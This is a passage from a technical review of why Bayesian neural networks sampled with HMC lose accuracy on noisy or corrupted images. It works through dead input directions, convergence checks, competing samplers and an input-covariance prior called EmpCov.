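with p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, u = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and v = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. Since q is zero in every training image, v never affects the likelihood. If w₁ and w₂ have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance, then so do u and v, and Lemma 1 applies to v. The MAP solution sets v to zero, which gives both pixels the same weight. A posterior sample gives them different weights at random, and this matters as soon as noise makes the pixels differ.

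Proposition 2 covers the general case. Let all first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance α², and let every training image satisfy

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀

where the squares of all the coefficients, including c₀, sum to one. Then, for every hidden unit, the combination c₁w₁ + … + c_m w_m − c₀b has the same distribution after training as before, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance α². The MAP solution sets this combination to zero.

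The proof treats the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. It then rotates the axes so that one points along (c₁, …, c_m, −c₀). Rotation leaves every weighted sum unchanged, and independent Gaussian weights of equal variance stay independent with the same variance. The input along the chosen axis is zero for every training image, so it is a dead input. The rotation step depends on the Gaussian prior. Lemma 1 also holds for an independent Laplace prior, but rotated Laplace weights are no longer independent.

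An input that stays at a nonzero constant during training complicates the comparison with the MAP solution. The covariate that Slavutsky and Blei hold constant in training raises this problem, because its effect is nearly indistinguishable from the intercept's in the training data. If a pixel always equals 1, the data determine only the sum of its weight and the bias, and a penalty on both splits that sum equally. The MAP solution then gives the pixel some weight, so its predictions change when the pixel does. They are completely unaffected only if the constant is zero, which can be ensured by first subtracting each input's training average.

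Exact relations are a limiting case, since real inputs are more often nearly constant along some direction. Bayesian linear regression shows how near is near enough. Consider a direction that is uncorrelated with the others. If the n training inputs have a spread of s along it and the labels have noise variance σ², the posterior variance of the matching weight is

1 / (1/α² + ns²/σ²)

With a prior variance of α² = 0.01, a noise variance of σ² = 1 and 60,000 training examples, the weight along a direction with a spread of 0.01 keeps 94% of its prior variance, compared with 14% for a spread of 0.1. A direction that varies only slightly can therefore behave almost like a dead one, even in a large training set.

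Izmailov and colleagues checked the prediction on MNIST with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. They projected the first-layer weights onto each direction. Along the low-variance directions, the HMC samples followed the prior almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to zero.

Unused weights can also occur deeper in a network. Some hidden units output zero for every training image, so the weights that carry their output to the next layer have no effect on the likelihood. Given the earlier layers, those weights keep their prior distribution, and they affect the prediction when a corrupted input activates the unit. Kobialka and colleagues show more generally that, under a local Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the posterior covariance equals the prior covariance along every direction in weight space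 that leaves the training predictions unchanged. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, derives this equality exactly for models that are linear in their weights.

Linear relations matter because the layers of standard networks compute weighted sums. Izmailov and colleagues also analyse a unit that multiplies powers of its inputs, for which the harmful relation is a product of powers that stays constant across the training data.

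### Image patches and convolutional layers

Each weight in a convolutional filter multiplies pixels from across the image, so a black border leaves no weight unused. But the filter processes one patch at a time, so it acts like a fully connected unit whose inputs are patches.

Proposition 3 applies the earlier argument to these patches. If every patch of the filter's size, from every training image, satisfies the same linear relation, then the corresponding combination of filter weights keeps its prior distribution in the posterior, while the MAP solution sets it to zero. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with 5-by-5 filters, so each filter has 25 weights for grey images and 75 for colour ones.

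Photographs probably satisfy such relations only approximately. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a fine checkerboard of alternating bright and dark pixels contributes very little to most patches. A filter's response to that pattern has little influence on how well the network fits the training set, but it could still have some, because 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs contain about 51 million patches and small effects add up. The proposition does not quantify the uncertainty that remains in that case. On MNIST patches, the measurements agreed with the theory. Along low-variance directions, the sampled filters followed the prior and the MAP filters were close to zero.

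### Noise breaks the relations and translation mostly keeps them

Independent noise with standard deviation s adds a variance of s² in every direction, regardless of the training images. With s = 0.1, the variance grows by 1% in a direction with a training variance of 1, but reaches about 100 times its original value in a direction with a training variance of 0.0001. Relative to the training data, the noise is therefore most unusual in the low-variance directions, where the posterior still resembles the prior.

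Moving an image a few pixels to the left barely changes the set of patches that a convolutional layer processes. Except at the edges, every patch in the moved image also occurs in the original, so any relation that held for all the original patches still holds. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed on corrupted MNIST images that translation left the distribution of patches along the principal components unchanged, while Gaussian noise raised the variance along all of them. A fully connected network has less protection, because translation can move part of a digit into pixels that were always black in training.

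This account explains the failure on noisy images better than the failure on blurred ones. The larger residual network was also vulnerable to blur, but ordinary blur averages neighbouring pixels and makes them more alike, so it should preserve the relation between them. Something else probably contributes to the failure on blurred images.

In the most direct test, Izmailov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST test images along either the 50 principal components with the highest variance or the 50 with the lowest. The Bayesian average and the MAP solution were about equally robust to noise along the high-variance components. When the noise was along the low-variance components, the Bayesian average lost accuracy, while the MAP solution was very robust.

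This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because a general weakness to noise would have appeared in both cases. But the test covers the extreme case, where the 50 lowest-variance directions do not vary at all in training, because more than 50 pixels are black in every MNIST training image. The result is less informative about photographs, where the relations are only approximate.

### What averaging does in a linear classifier

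An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A linear classifier decides between "frog" and "cat". For one picture, the inputs that varied in training give log-odds for "frog" with a posterior mean of 4 and a variance of 0.25. The classifier also has 300 dead inputs, whose weights still have their prior mean of zero and variance of 0.01.

Suppose we add noise with standard deviation s to the dead inputs only. This changes the log-odds by a sum of 300 products, each a noise value times a random weight. Across posterior samples, the sum has a mean of zero and a variance of about 300 × 0.01 × s² = 3s². The total variance of the log-odds is then v = 0.25 + 3s².

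To average the resulting probabilities, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation. For log-odds with mean m and variance v, it is

averaged probability ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

| Spread of the noise | Variance of the log-odds | Averaged confidence in "frog" | Samples that favour "cat" | MAP confidence |
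|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 97% | 0% | 98% |
| 1 | 3.25 | 93% | 1% | 98% |
| 3 | 27.25 | 76% | 22% | 98% |

The MAP confidence does not change, because the MAP solution gives the dead inputs no weight. Izmailov and colleagues used the same prior variance, 0.01, for their MNIST networks, and in one test they added noise with a spread of 3. This noise is heavy because they had rescaled the pixel values by the training statistics. In the example, noise with a spread of 0.3 lowers confidence by only one percentage point. Noise this faint would lower confidence to 76% only if there were 30,000 dead inputs instead of 300.

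Averaging makes this classifier less confident but never changes its answer. For every posterior sample in which the dead inputs add 5 to the log-odds, there is an equally probable one in which they subtract 5. The log-odds stay centred on 4, so the averaged probability of "frog" stays above 50% however strong the noise is. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, under their approximation, averaging over Gaussian weights leaves the decision boundary of any two-class network unchanged. Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression the averaged prediction equals the MAP prediction for every input, so noise in a dead direction widens the error bar without moving the prediction.

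If real networks were linear in their weights, the Bayesian average's predictions for the grainy frog image could therefore be underconfident, but they would be as accurate as the MAP solution's.

### How a nonlinear network also loses accuracy

Random contributions no longer cancel once they pass through an activation function. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so lowering a negative input has no effect on the output, while raising it enough can make the output positive.

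Suppose a network has 20 hidden units that respond to cat-like features. On a clean picture of a frog, each unit has an input of −1, so it outputs zero. Let the log-odds for "frog" be 4 minus half the sum of the 20 outputs, so the network is 98% confident on the clean picture. Each unit is also connected to the 300 dead inputs by its own independent weights, which have variance 0.01.

Noise of spread 1 adds a random term with variance 3 to each unit's input. The average output of a unit rises from 0 to 0.30, the average log-odds fall from 4 to about 1, and the averaged confidence in "frog" falls to about two-thirds. With noise of spread 3, the average output is 1.6 and the average log-odds are −12. The Bayesian average then gives "frog" a probability below 5%, so it predicts "cat" with high confidence. The MAP solution still gives "frog" a probability of 98%.

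The example exaggerates the error because it leaves out units that respond to frog-like features. Noise would switch on some of those too, and their effect would partly offset the error. But the two effects are not guaranteed to balance. Drawing more posterior samples does not help, because the shift is already in the average.

A uniform change in brightness can cause a related problem. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output at every position by c times the sum of the filter's weights. If this change is strongly negative, the ReLU outputs zero across the whole image, so later layers receive nothing from that filter. Izmailov and colleagues use this to explain why their Bayesian convolutional networks did badly on brightened and foggy digits, which were on average 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations brighter than the clean ones. Clean patches vary in overall brightness,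 so it is not a dead direction, and this weakness is separate from the one that noise exposes.

### The same failure with very few training images

If unused directions are the problem, a Bayesian network should also do badly on clean test images when it has very little training data. For MNIST, each hidden unit has 784 weights and a bias, but 50 training images can determine at most 50 combinations of these 785 numbers. At least 735 combinations keep their prior distribution. New digits differ from the training digits in many of those directions, even without added noise.

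Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network on small subsets of MNIST:

| Training images | MAP accuracy | HMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

The gap was 13 percentage points with 50 images and had disappeared with 1,000. Their explanation is that 1,000 images of digits are enough to show which directions hardly vary, and that these directions are much the same in the test set.

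The pattern agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence than the directional noise test, because a small training set leaves a network uncertain about everything, not only about directions that did not vary in the training data. The variation that 50 digits fail to cover includes real differences in how people write, not just noise, yet the MAP solution was still more accurate. Ignoring an unknown direction apparently hurt accuracy less than responding to it randomly. Accuracy does not show which network had the better uncertainty, though, and the Bayesian network's lower confidence may have been justified.

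### When the extra doubt is right

Lemma 1 does not depend on what a dead input measures. Suppose every patient in a training set had a normal blood sodium level, and a new patient has a very high one. The weight on sodium still has its prior distribution, so a Bayesian classifier becomes less confident, while the MAP solution is unaffected by the abnormal value. Most people would prefer the Bayesian classifier's response in this case. The calculation is identical when the dead input is a border pixel lit up by sensor noise, but most people would then prefer the MAP solution's.

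The linear example puts numbers on this. Take noise of spread 3, assume that the classifier is right about the inputs that varied in training, and consider two possible worlds. In one, the 300 dead inputs have no bearing on the label, so the true log-odds are still 4. In the other, they affect the label through true weights as large as the prior expects, and the picture shows a frog only about 76% of the time. The expected log loss, where lower is better, is:

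| Forecast for "frog" | The dead inputs are noise | The dead inputs carry information |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (MAP) | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 76% (Bayesian average) | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The MAP forecast has the lower expected loss only if the chance that the inputs carry information is below about one in three.

The first two views disagree here. People who want a confident answer on recognisable inputs hold that grain is noise, and that this is known before seeing any data. Others want uncertainty to grow as inputs move away from the data, because a direction that never varied in training might matter and the training set cannot rule that out. Each side's forecast is the better one in one column of the table.

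Some researchers welcome the extra variance that Izmailov and colleagues consider a defect. Miani builds a posterior that varies the weights only in directions that leave the training predictions fixed, and uses the spread of predictions at a new input to measure uncertainty. The samples represent how a prediction could be wrong even though the model still fits the data. Kristiadi and colleagues likewise present lower confidence far from the data as a remedy for overconfidence.

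The choice of prior also depends on a judgement about whether low-variance input directions are informative. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, contrast two priors. Under Zellner's g-prior (1986), weights tend to be larger in directions where the inputs vary little, so that every direction has the same influence on the output. Under a prior that Izmailov and colleagues propose, weights tend to be smaller in those directions. Wang and Aitchison suspect that Zellner's prior is best when informative inputs have very different scales, and that the opposite choice is best for images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative.

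A prior can also express doubt about which case applies. In the linear example, suppose the prior gives the 300 inputs a 10% chance of carrying information and a 90% chance of being noise. The averaged confidence under heavy noise is then 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 76%, or about 96%. Whoever builds the classifier has to choose the 10%, because training data in which those inputs stay constant can't change it.

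## What near-exact sampling found on corrupted images, and whether it reached the posterior

In theory, an exact posterior can do badly on noisy images. To measure how badly, one has to sample the posterior of a realistic network, and the main attempt is the 2021 HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues. Two of those researchers later co-wrote the covariate shift paper that supplied the theory.

### How the experiment worked

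Izmailov and colleagues used a modified ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the other images in its batch, with a normalisation that treats each image separately. They also replaced the ReLU with a smooth activation function, because HMC then accepted more of its proposed moves. They trained the network on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a number that divides evenly among 512 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

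The experiments did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. With random copies, the training objective no longer corresponds to a proper likelihood, so it is unclear which posterior a sampler should draw from. Partly because they were trained without augmentation, the ordinary networks in the comparison are weak. They classified 83.4% of clean test images correctly, against 96.0% for the larger network in the SNGP experiments.

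To produce one sample, HMC gives the weights a random push, follows the resulting motion for 70,248 small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Every step requires a pass through the whole training set, and one sample took about an hour. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, which are independent runs from different starting points. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, or 720 in total. The runs took about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 to train one ordinary network.

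The ordinary networks used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay, so each approximates the MAP solution. The corrupted images covered 16 types of corruption at all five severities:

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
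| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |

On clean images, HMC beat the single network by six points and the ensemble by one. It also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and on a set of film reviews. On corrupted images it came last, although the gap between its average and the single network's is within the variation between runs. The drop from clean to corrupted images is more informative than the rank, since HMC lost 1.5 times as much as the single network and far more than the ensemble.

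In the most quoted result, which is also the most extreme, HMC classified 44% of images correctly and the MAP solution 69%. These images had the heaviest pixelation (severity 5) and may no longer count as mildly damaged.

### Where the ranking changes

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, broke the HMC results down by severity. They averaged over 15 types of corruption and trained their own deep ensemble with the same network design and the same number of images:

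| Severity | HMC | Deep ensemble | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% | 84.9% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 76.4% | 82.4% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 72.3% | 80.3% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 65.7% | 76.5% | 10.8 |
| 5 | 57.3% | 71.4% | 14.1 |

HMC slightly outperforms the ensemble on clean images but falls behind it at the lowest corruption severity. The gap is small there and five times as large at severity 5. The failure therefore extends to mild corruption, but the dramatic figures come from severe corruption.

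The change comes later against a single ordinary network, which Izmailov and colleagues report overtakes HMC at high severities. The two averages over all severities are almost equal, so HMC must have been ahead, on average, at the lower ones. The near-exact Bayesian network would therefore probably still have been the better choice of the two for lightly damaged photographs.

That conclusion holds for an average over many kinds of corruption, but it may not hold for the grainy frog. Noise was among the worst corruptions for the Bayesian networks in both papers, so under noise the ranking could change at a lower severity than the averages suggest.

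Changes other than damage gave mixed results. In the covariate-shift paper, Izmailov and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on three further shifts:

- On STL-10, the other collection of natural photographs, the Bayesian network trained on CIFAR-10 beat the MAP solution but lost clearly to the ensemble.
- On house numbers, after training on handwritten digits, it lost to both by nearly 20 points.
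- In the third test, ten pixels revealed the digit in every training image but were no longer informative at test time. The Bayesian network got 64.3% right, the MAP solution 48.6% and the ensemble 73.0%.

STL-10 is the mildest of these shifts and the closest to what a deployed classifier might meet when photographs come from a new source. A near-exact posterior handled it better than ordinary training did, so the weakness is not a general inability to handle new inputs. This fits an explanation based on particular directions in input space.

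### Likelihood and calibration

A model that gets more images wrong can still have reasonable uncertainty, if it is less confident about them. In the HMC study, both accuracy and log-likelihood were poor on corrupted images, while calibration error results were mixed. According to the covariate-shift paper, the ResNet-20's average log-likelihood at severity 5 was only slightly worse than the MAP solution's.

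Two classifiers can differ widely in accuracy but have almost the same log-likelihood. In a hypothetical example, one classifier is right on 44% of images and always assigns 44% probability to its predicted class, while the other is right on 69% but always assigns 98%. If each spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, their log losses are 1.92 and 1.91. Log loss penalises the second classifier's confident mistakes so heavily that its higher accuracy barely improves its score.

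For the smaller network too, uncertainty in the predictions partly offset the errors. Its log-likelihood was better than the MAP solution's on average, but did not beat a deep ensemble's under heavy corruption.

The uncertainty comes from disagreement between samples rather than uncertainty within each one. For some clean test images, successive HMC samples gave the true class probabilities that swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0. Averaging these confident but contradictory predictions produced moderate probabilities. On clean images, the HMC average was slightly underconfident, while the single ordinary network was very overconfident.

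Averaging also has to make up for the poor quality of individual samples. Izmailov and colleagues point out that HMC samples fit the training data less closely than an ordinarily trained network, because the posterior contains far more parameter settings that fit fairly well than ones that fit best. An average of many such samples beats the ordinary network on clean images, but not under noise. On handwritten digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3, a single ordinary network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample only about 20%.

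### The same posterior as a detector

The HMC study also tested whether low confidence could distinguish images in other datasets from familiar ones, which were clean CIFAR-10 photographs. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance in feature space | 0.882 | 0.991 |

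HMC was slightly better than the ensemble and worse than the Mahalanobis method, which is built for detection. Kim and colleagues obtained nearly the same HMC scores, 0.853 and 0.892, but found a much larger difference between HMC and their deep ensemble when networks trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect house numbers. HMC scored 0.858 and the ensemble 0.545, barely better than chance.

The same posterior can therefore be fairly good at detecting unfamiliar images but poor at classifying damaged images. All the familiar images in the detection test are clean, so its scores don't show the problem with noise.

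### Whether the chains agree

These results describe the posterior only if HMC sampled it. HMC is guaranteed to do so as the run length goes to infinity, but nobody can prove that a finite run was long enough. The chains might have missed large parts of the posterior.

The standard check is a number called R̂ (pronounced "R-hat"). It compares how much a quantity varies between chains with how much it varies within each chain. For three long chains, the version in the HMC study is approximately

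R̂ ≈ 1 + (4/3) × V/W

where V is the variance of the three chain averages and W is the average variance inside a chain. Take the probability that a picture shows a frog, and suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain. If the chain averages are 0.73, 0.75 and 0.77, R̂ is about 1.05, and any one chain represents the others well. If they are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, R̂ is about 4, and each chain has evidently settled somewhere of its own.

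Izmailov and colleagues calculated R̂ for every weight and for every class probability on the clean test data. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities and 98% of those for film reviews. It was also low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space.

Some disagreement between chains about weights is harmless, because swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, leaves a network's predictions unchanged. A layer of 16 interchangeable units has about 21 trillion equivalent arrangements. Staying in one of them does not affect a chain's predictions, although its weights will not match those of a chain in another.

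The agreement about predictions is less complete than it first appears. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, one contributor objected that an R̂ cutoff of 1.1 is loose and that current advice is 1.01. Stan's R̂ takes a square root that the HMC study's formula omits, so 1.1 in the study corresponds to roughly 1.04 in Stan. The study's cutoff is therefore stricter than it looks but still looser than the recommended 1.01, and 9% of the probabilities exceeded the study's cutoff.

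Matthew Hoffman, who co-wrote the HMC study, said in the discussion that he was surprised by how well the chains agreed. He added that if swapped units were the only obstacle, their predictions should have matched everywhere, but they did not quite match. He was "still not sure that anyone (including us)" had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network.

The R̂ values for predictions come from clean images, so they don't show whether the chains agreed on corrupted ones. The closest substitute compares one chain with the other two combined. They chose the same class for 94.0% of clean images and 86.0% of corrupted ones. The chains made different mistakes on corrupted images, but accuracy varied by only about one percentage point between runs, so one stray chain did not cause the poor results.

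### The argument from basin volume

In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq doubts that the chains covered the posterior. He assumes that Bayesian updating is the best possible way to learn from data, so SGD should at most equal it. He reads the HMC study as finding that Bayesian networks generalise worse than SGD, and concludes that the sampler is probably at fault. Good agreement in predictions does not reassure him, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. He suggests the chains may have hopped quickly between basins (regions of weight settings that all fit the data well) instead of spending more time in the larger ones.

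The size of a basin matters in his argument because of singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. With the toy loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. With the loss w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the settings below the same limit inside a unit square form a strip with an area of 0.02, 64 times as large. As the limit falls, the strip's area also shrinks more slowly than the disc's, in proportion to the square root of the limit. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that the exponent in this relationship, the local learning coefficient, governs how the posterior concentrates near a minimum.

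With more data, the posterior concentrates on weights with lower loss, so the strip's advantage grows. A network whose fit depends on fewer combinations of weights computes a simpler function in this sense, and simpler functions tend to generalise better. A sampler that drew too often from small basins would therefore make worse predictions.

Bushnaq's starting point needs correcting. HMC generalised better than SGD on clean test images, by six points on CIFAR-10, and fell behind only on corrupted ones. This also counts against his explanation, because if the chains had favoured small basins full of badly generalising solutions, HMC should have done poorly on clean images too.

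The optimality of Bayesian updating also does not extend to corrupted images. Bayesian predictions are the best on average if the prior and likelihood correctly describe how all the data arise, including the test data. A Gaussian prior over weights does not correctly account for grain in the test images, so ordinary training can give better predictions on them.

The large R̂ values for some weights are also evidence against rapid hopping between basins. Chains that moved freely would visit the same regions and produce values near 1. Izmailov and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a chain jumps between isolated regions, and Hoffman took the values to mean that HMC was not finding paths between them.

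Another version of the objection still applies. If each chain stayed in the region where it started, the study gave three regions equal weight, whatever their sizes. Those sizes could differ enormously, since a basin only 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume. Three chains cannot establish the regions' relative sizes, and neither can R̂ if all three chains missed the largest region.

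The volume argument gives little reason to expect that the right proportions would make the network more robust to noise, because it measures volume by the fit to the training data. In the toy example, the strip is large because w₂ has no effect on the training loss. If w₂ is the weight of a pixel that is always black in training, settings in the strip that differ only in w₂ give different predictions once noise brightens that pixel. A sampler that favoured large basins would not remove this variation and might add to it.

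The link between large basins and simple functions is uncertain too. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay sympathetic to singular learning theory, notes that the theory's exact results assume a fixed number of weights and unlimited data. Real networks have so many weights that it may be impossible to get enough data. In one of the essay's examples, a network that learns modular addition, the relevant volume does not come from the region around any single solution. The theory may still describe the general tendency correctly, but it cannot show that these particular chains were in the wrong place.

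### Reasons to think a better sampler would fail too

The result about dead inputs concerns the exact posterior, so a perfect sampler would reproduce the problem.

HMC also happens to be very good at sampling the weights of dead inputs. Suppose a weight has a Gaussian posterior with mean zero and standard deviation α, independent of everything else. In HMC's simulated motion, it swings back and forth like a pendulum:

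w(t) = w₀ cos(t/α) + α m₀ sin(t/α)

Here w₀ is the starting value and m₀ is the random push, drawn from a standard Gaussian. Izmailov and colleagues set the length of each run of motion to t = πα/2, a quarter of a full swing. The cosine is then zero and the sine is one, so the weight equals αm₀, a fresh draw from the correct distribution that is independent of the old value. Apart from small errors from the finite steps, each accepted move therefore samples every dead weight correctly, even if the chain is stuck in one region for the other weights. A contributor to the Stan discussion made the related point that weights that do nothing look like the prior in every chain, so they pass the R̂ test easily.

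If such weights cause the trouble on noisy images, it comes from the part of the posterior that HMC samples best. The directional noise test on handwritten digits supports this, because there is no obvious reason why a generally faulty sampler would do worse than the MAP solution only along the directions that never varied in training.

Drawing more samples does not help much either. In the covariate-shift paper, Izmailov and colleagues followed the accuracy of a small digit classifier as the number of HMC samples grew:

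| Test images | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Impulse noise | 85.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
| Brightness | 23.7% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Stripes | 28.2% | 34.8% | 38.0% |

Corrupted images need more samples than clean ones, which makes sense if the samples disagree about them more. But most of the improvement comes early, and extra samples don't help with the brightness corruption at all. This rules out too few samples as the main cause for this network, though the sampler may still have missed a region of the posterior.

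### A second sampler with similar predictions

Independent evidence would have to come from a sampler that works differently. Kim and colleagues built one called Learning to Explore (L2E). Like HMC, it treats the weights as a moving particle, but two small neural networks replace the usual rule for how the particle's momentum affects its motion. Kim and colleagues trained the networks on many small image tasks, not including CIFAR-10, to produce samples that predicted well when averaged. L2E uses small batches of data, so it needs much less computation than HMC.

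On clean CIFAR-10 images, L2E chose the same class as HMC 94.6% of the time, about as often as the HMC chains agreed with one another. A deep ensemble matched HMC 92.0% of the time. Under corruption, L2E showed a milder form of HMC's weakness. Its accuracy fell by 21 points between severity 1 and severity 5, from 84.6% to 63.9%, while HMC's fell by 25 points and the ensemble's by 14.

L2E also partly addresses Bushnaq's concern. The test error rises along the straight line between any two of its samples, which suggests that one chain visits several basins, and 97% of its weights passed a version of R̂ that checks whether a chain is consistent with itself. Although L2E moves more freely in weight space, it is still less robust to heavy corruption than an ensemble.

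This is supporting evidence, not confirmation. Kim and colleagues rewarded L2E for good predictions, not for visiting regions in proportion to their posterior probability, so it could resemble HMC without sampling the posterior correctly. At severity 1, L2E was also within half a point of the ensemble, while HMC was almost three points behind. A method can evidently agree closely with HMC on clean images and still differ from it under mild corruption, the case that matters most here.

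Hitchcock and Hoogland also give a theoretical reason for caution about samplers that use small batches. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient of the log posterior does not grow too fast, and they show that this assumption fails even for simple networks. If the output is w₁w₂x, the squared error has a term of degree four in the weights, and its gradient has terms of degree three. When the weights are large, a sampler that takes fixed steps along such a gradient can overshoot by more each time and diverge. HMC's accept-or-reject test guards against this, so the problem does not directly affect the HMC study, but it limits how much we can conclude about the exact posterior from small-batch samplers.

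In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the errors from small batches. They adapted a fast sampler that simulates a particle with constant total energy, and used the randomness of the batches in place of added noise. They proved that this works only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. On one standard test distribution, uneven noise raised the bias of the simplest version from 0.002 to 0.302, and rescaling the gradients lowered it to 0.046.

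When a pixel is black in every training image, its weight gets no gradient from those images, so changing the batch adds no randomness to that weight. Batch noise is then unavoidably uneven across weights. A sampler that depends on it could be least reliable for the weights that determine how the network responds to noisy photographs, where those pixels are no longer black. Sommer and colleagues address uneven noise in general, and a test on corrupted images would show whether their correction is good enough for this case.

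If the samplers are roughly right, we still need to explain why SGD is more robust. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They find that where SGD settles into a steady state, its distribution is effectively a tempered version of the posterior, limited to the regions that training can reach. That would fit the results on noise, since nothing pushes training that starts from small weights toward the large random values that unused weights have in a posterior sample.

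### What is unproved for large networks

The argument is strongest for small networks on handwritten digits, where some inputs are exactly dead and the researchers tested their effect directly. For the ResNet-20 and photographs, the linear relations are only approximate, and no theorem establishes how much accuracy a network loses. Izmailov and colleagues expect their analysis to apply to deeper networks because the small network and the ResNet-20 had similar weaknesses. They acknowledge that HMC requires so much computation that they could experiment only with small models and datasets.

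The theory explains at least one other failure better than it explains the largest, the 25-point gap on pixelated images. Like blur, pixelation makes most neighbouring pixels more alike, so it should largely preserve the relation between them that noise destroys. Its regular grid of sharp edges may be unusual enough to excite poorly determined weights, but the gap could also have another cause, such as the worse fit of individual samples or an unrepresentative set of regions.

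Doubts about convergence therefore matter more for the ResNet-20 than for the digit classifiers. In the HMC study, a very long and careful attempt at exact inference produced a network that is fragile under corruption, but this does not establish that the ResNet-20's exact posterior is equally fragile.

Repeating the directional noise test on the ResNet-20 would help identify the cause. The test would add noise in directions along which small patches of the training photographs hardly vary and, as a control, noise of equal strength in high-variance directions. If only the low-variance noise hurt HMC more than the MAP solution, the explanation from digits would also apply to photographs. If both kinds did, the cause would have to be the sampler or some other property of the posterior.

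## Whether better priors, likelihoods or temperatures repair the failure

If the standard prior causes the failure on noisy images, a better prior should fix it, so every attempted repair also tests the explanation. But a setting chosen because it improves results on foggy digits may not help on snowy ones. A repair is more convincing if its designer could have specified it before looking at any corrupted test images.

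Changing the shape of the prior while keeping the weights independent does not repair the failure. Izmailov and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with three other families, including the heavier-tailed Laplace and Student-t distributions, and tested several settings of each on corrupted digits. Student-t priors matched or beat the MAP solution on rotated, sheared, rescaled and shifted digits, but every family did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. The theory predicts the failure under noise, because a weight on a dead input has a posterior equal to its prior, whatever the prior's shape.

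### A prior that follows the training inputs

The main repair that Izmailov and colleagues propose narrows the prior in the directions where the training inputs hardly vary. They subtract the average training image, compute the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs, and give the weights of each first-layer unit the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI)

They call it EmpCov, for empirical covariance. Along a principal component with input variance σ², the weights have a prior variance of ασ² + ε, where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the variance above zero in every direction. In a dead direction σ² is zero, so the prior variance is just ε. For a convolutional layer, they use the covariance of the image patches that the filter processes. All later layers keep the ordinary Gaussian prior.

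The posterior still equals the prior in a dead direction, but the prior is now so narrow that a sampled network behaves almost like the MAP solution there. In the earlier linear example, the weights on 300 dead inputs had variance 0.01, and noise with standard deviation 3 cut the confidence in "frog" from 98% to 76%. If the weight variance is instead ε = 0.0001, the same noise adds 0.27 to the variance of the log-odds rather than 27, and confidence barely falls.

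EmpCov uses the training images, but not their labels or any test images. It encodes the belief that a direction in which photographs hardly vary is unlikely to matter for the label. Someone could hold this belief before seeing any corrupted image. EmpCov also gives every hidden unit in a layer the same prior, so swapping two units leaves the posterior density unchanged, a symmetry that Kobialka and colleagues value in the independent Gaussian.

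With a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, EmpCov improved accuracy on most shifts, most clearly under noise and on images from other datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles in log-likelihood and calibration error. But under reduced contrast it remained less accurate than the MAP solution. That failure probably has another cause, because lowering the contrast pulls pixels towards a common grey and mostly preserves the relations between neighbouring pixels.

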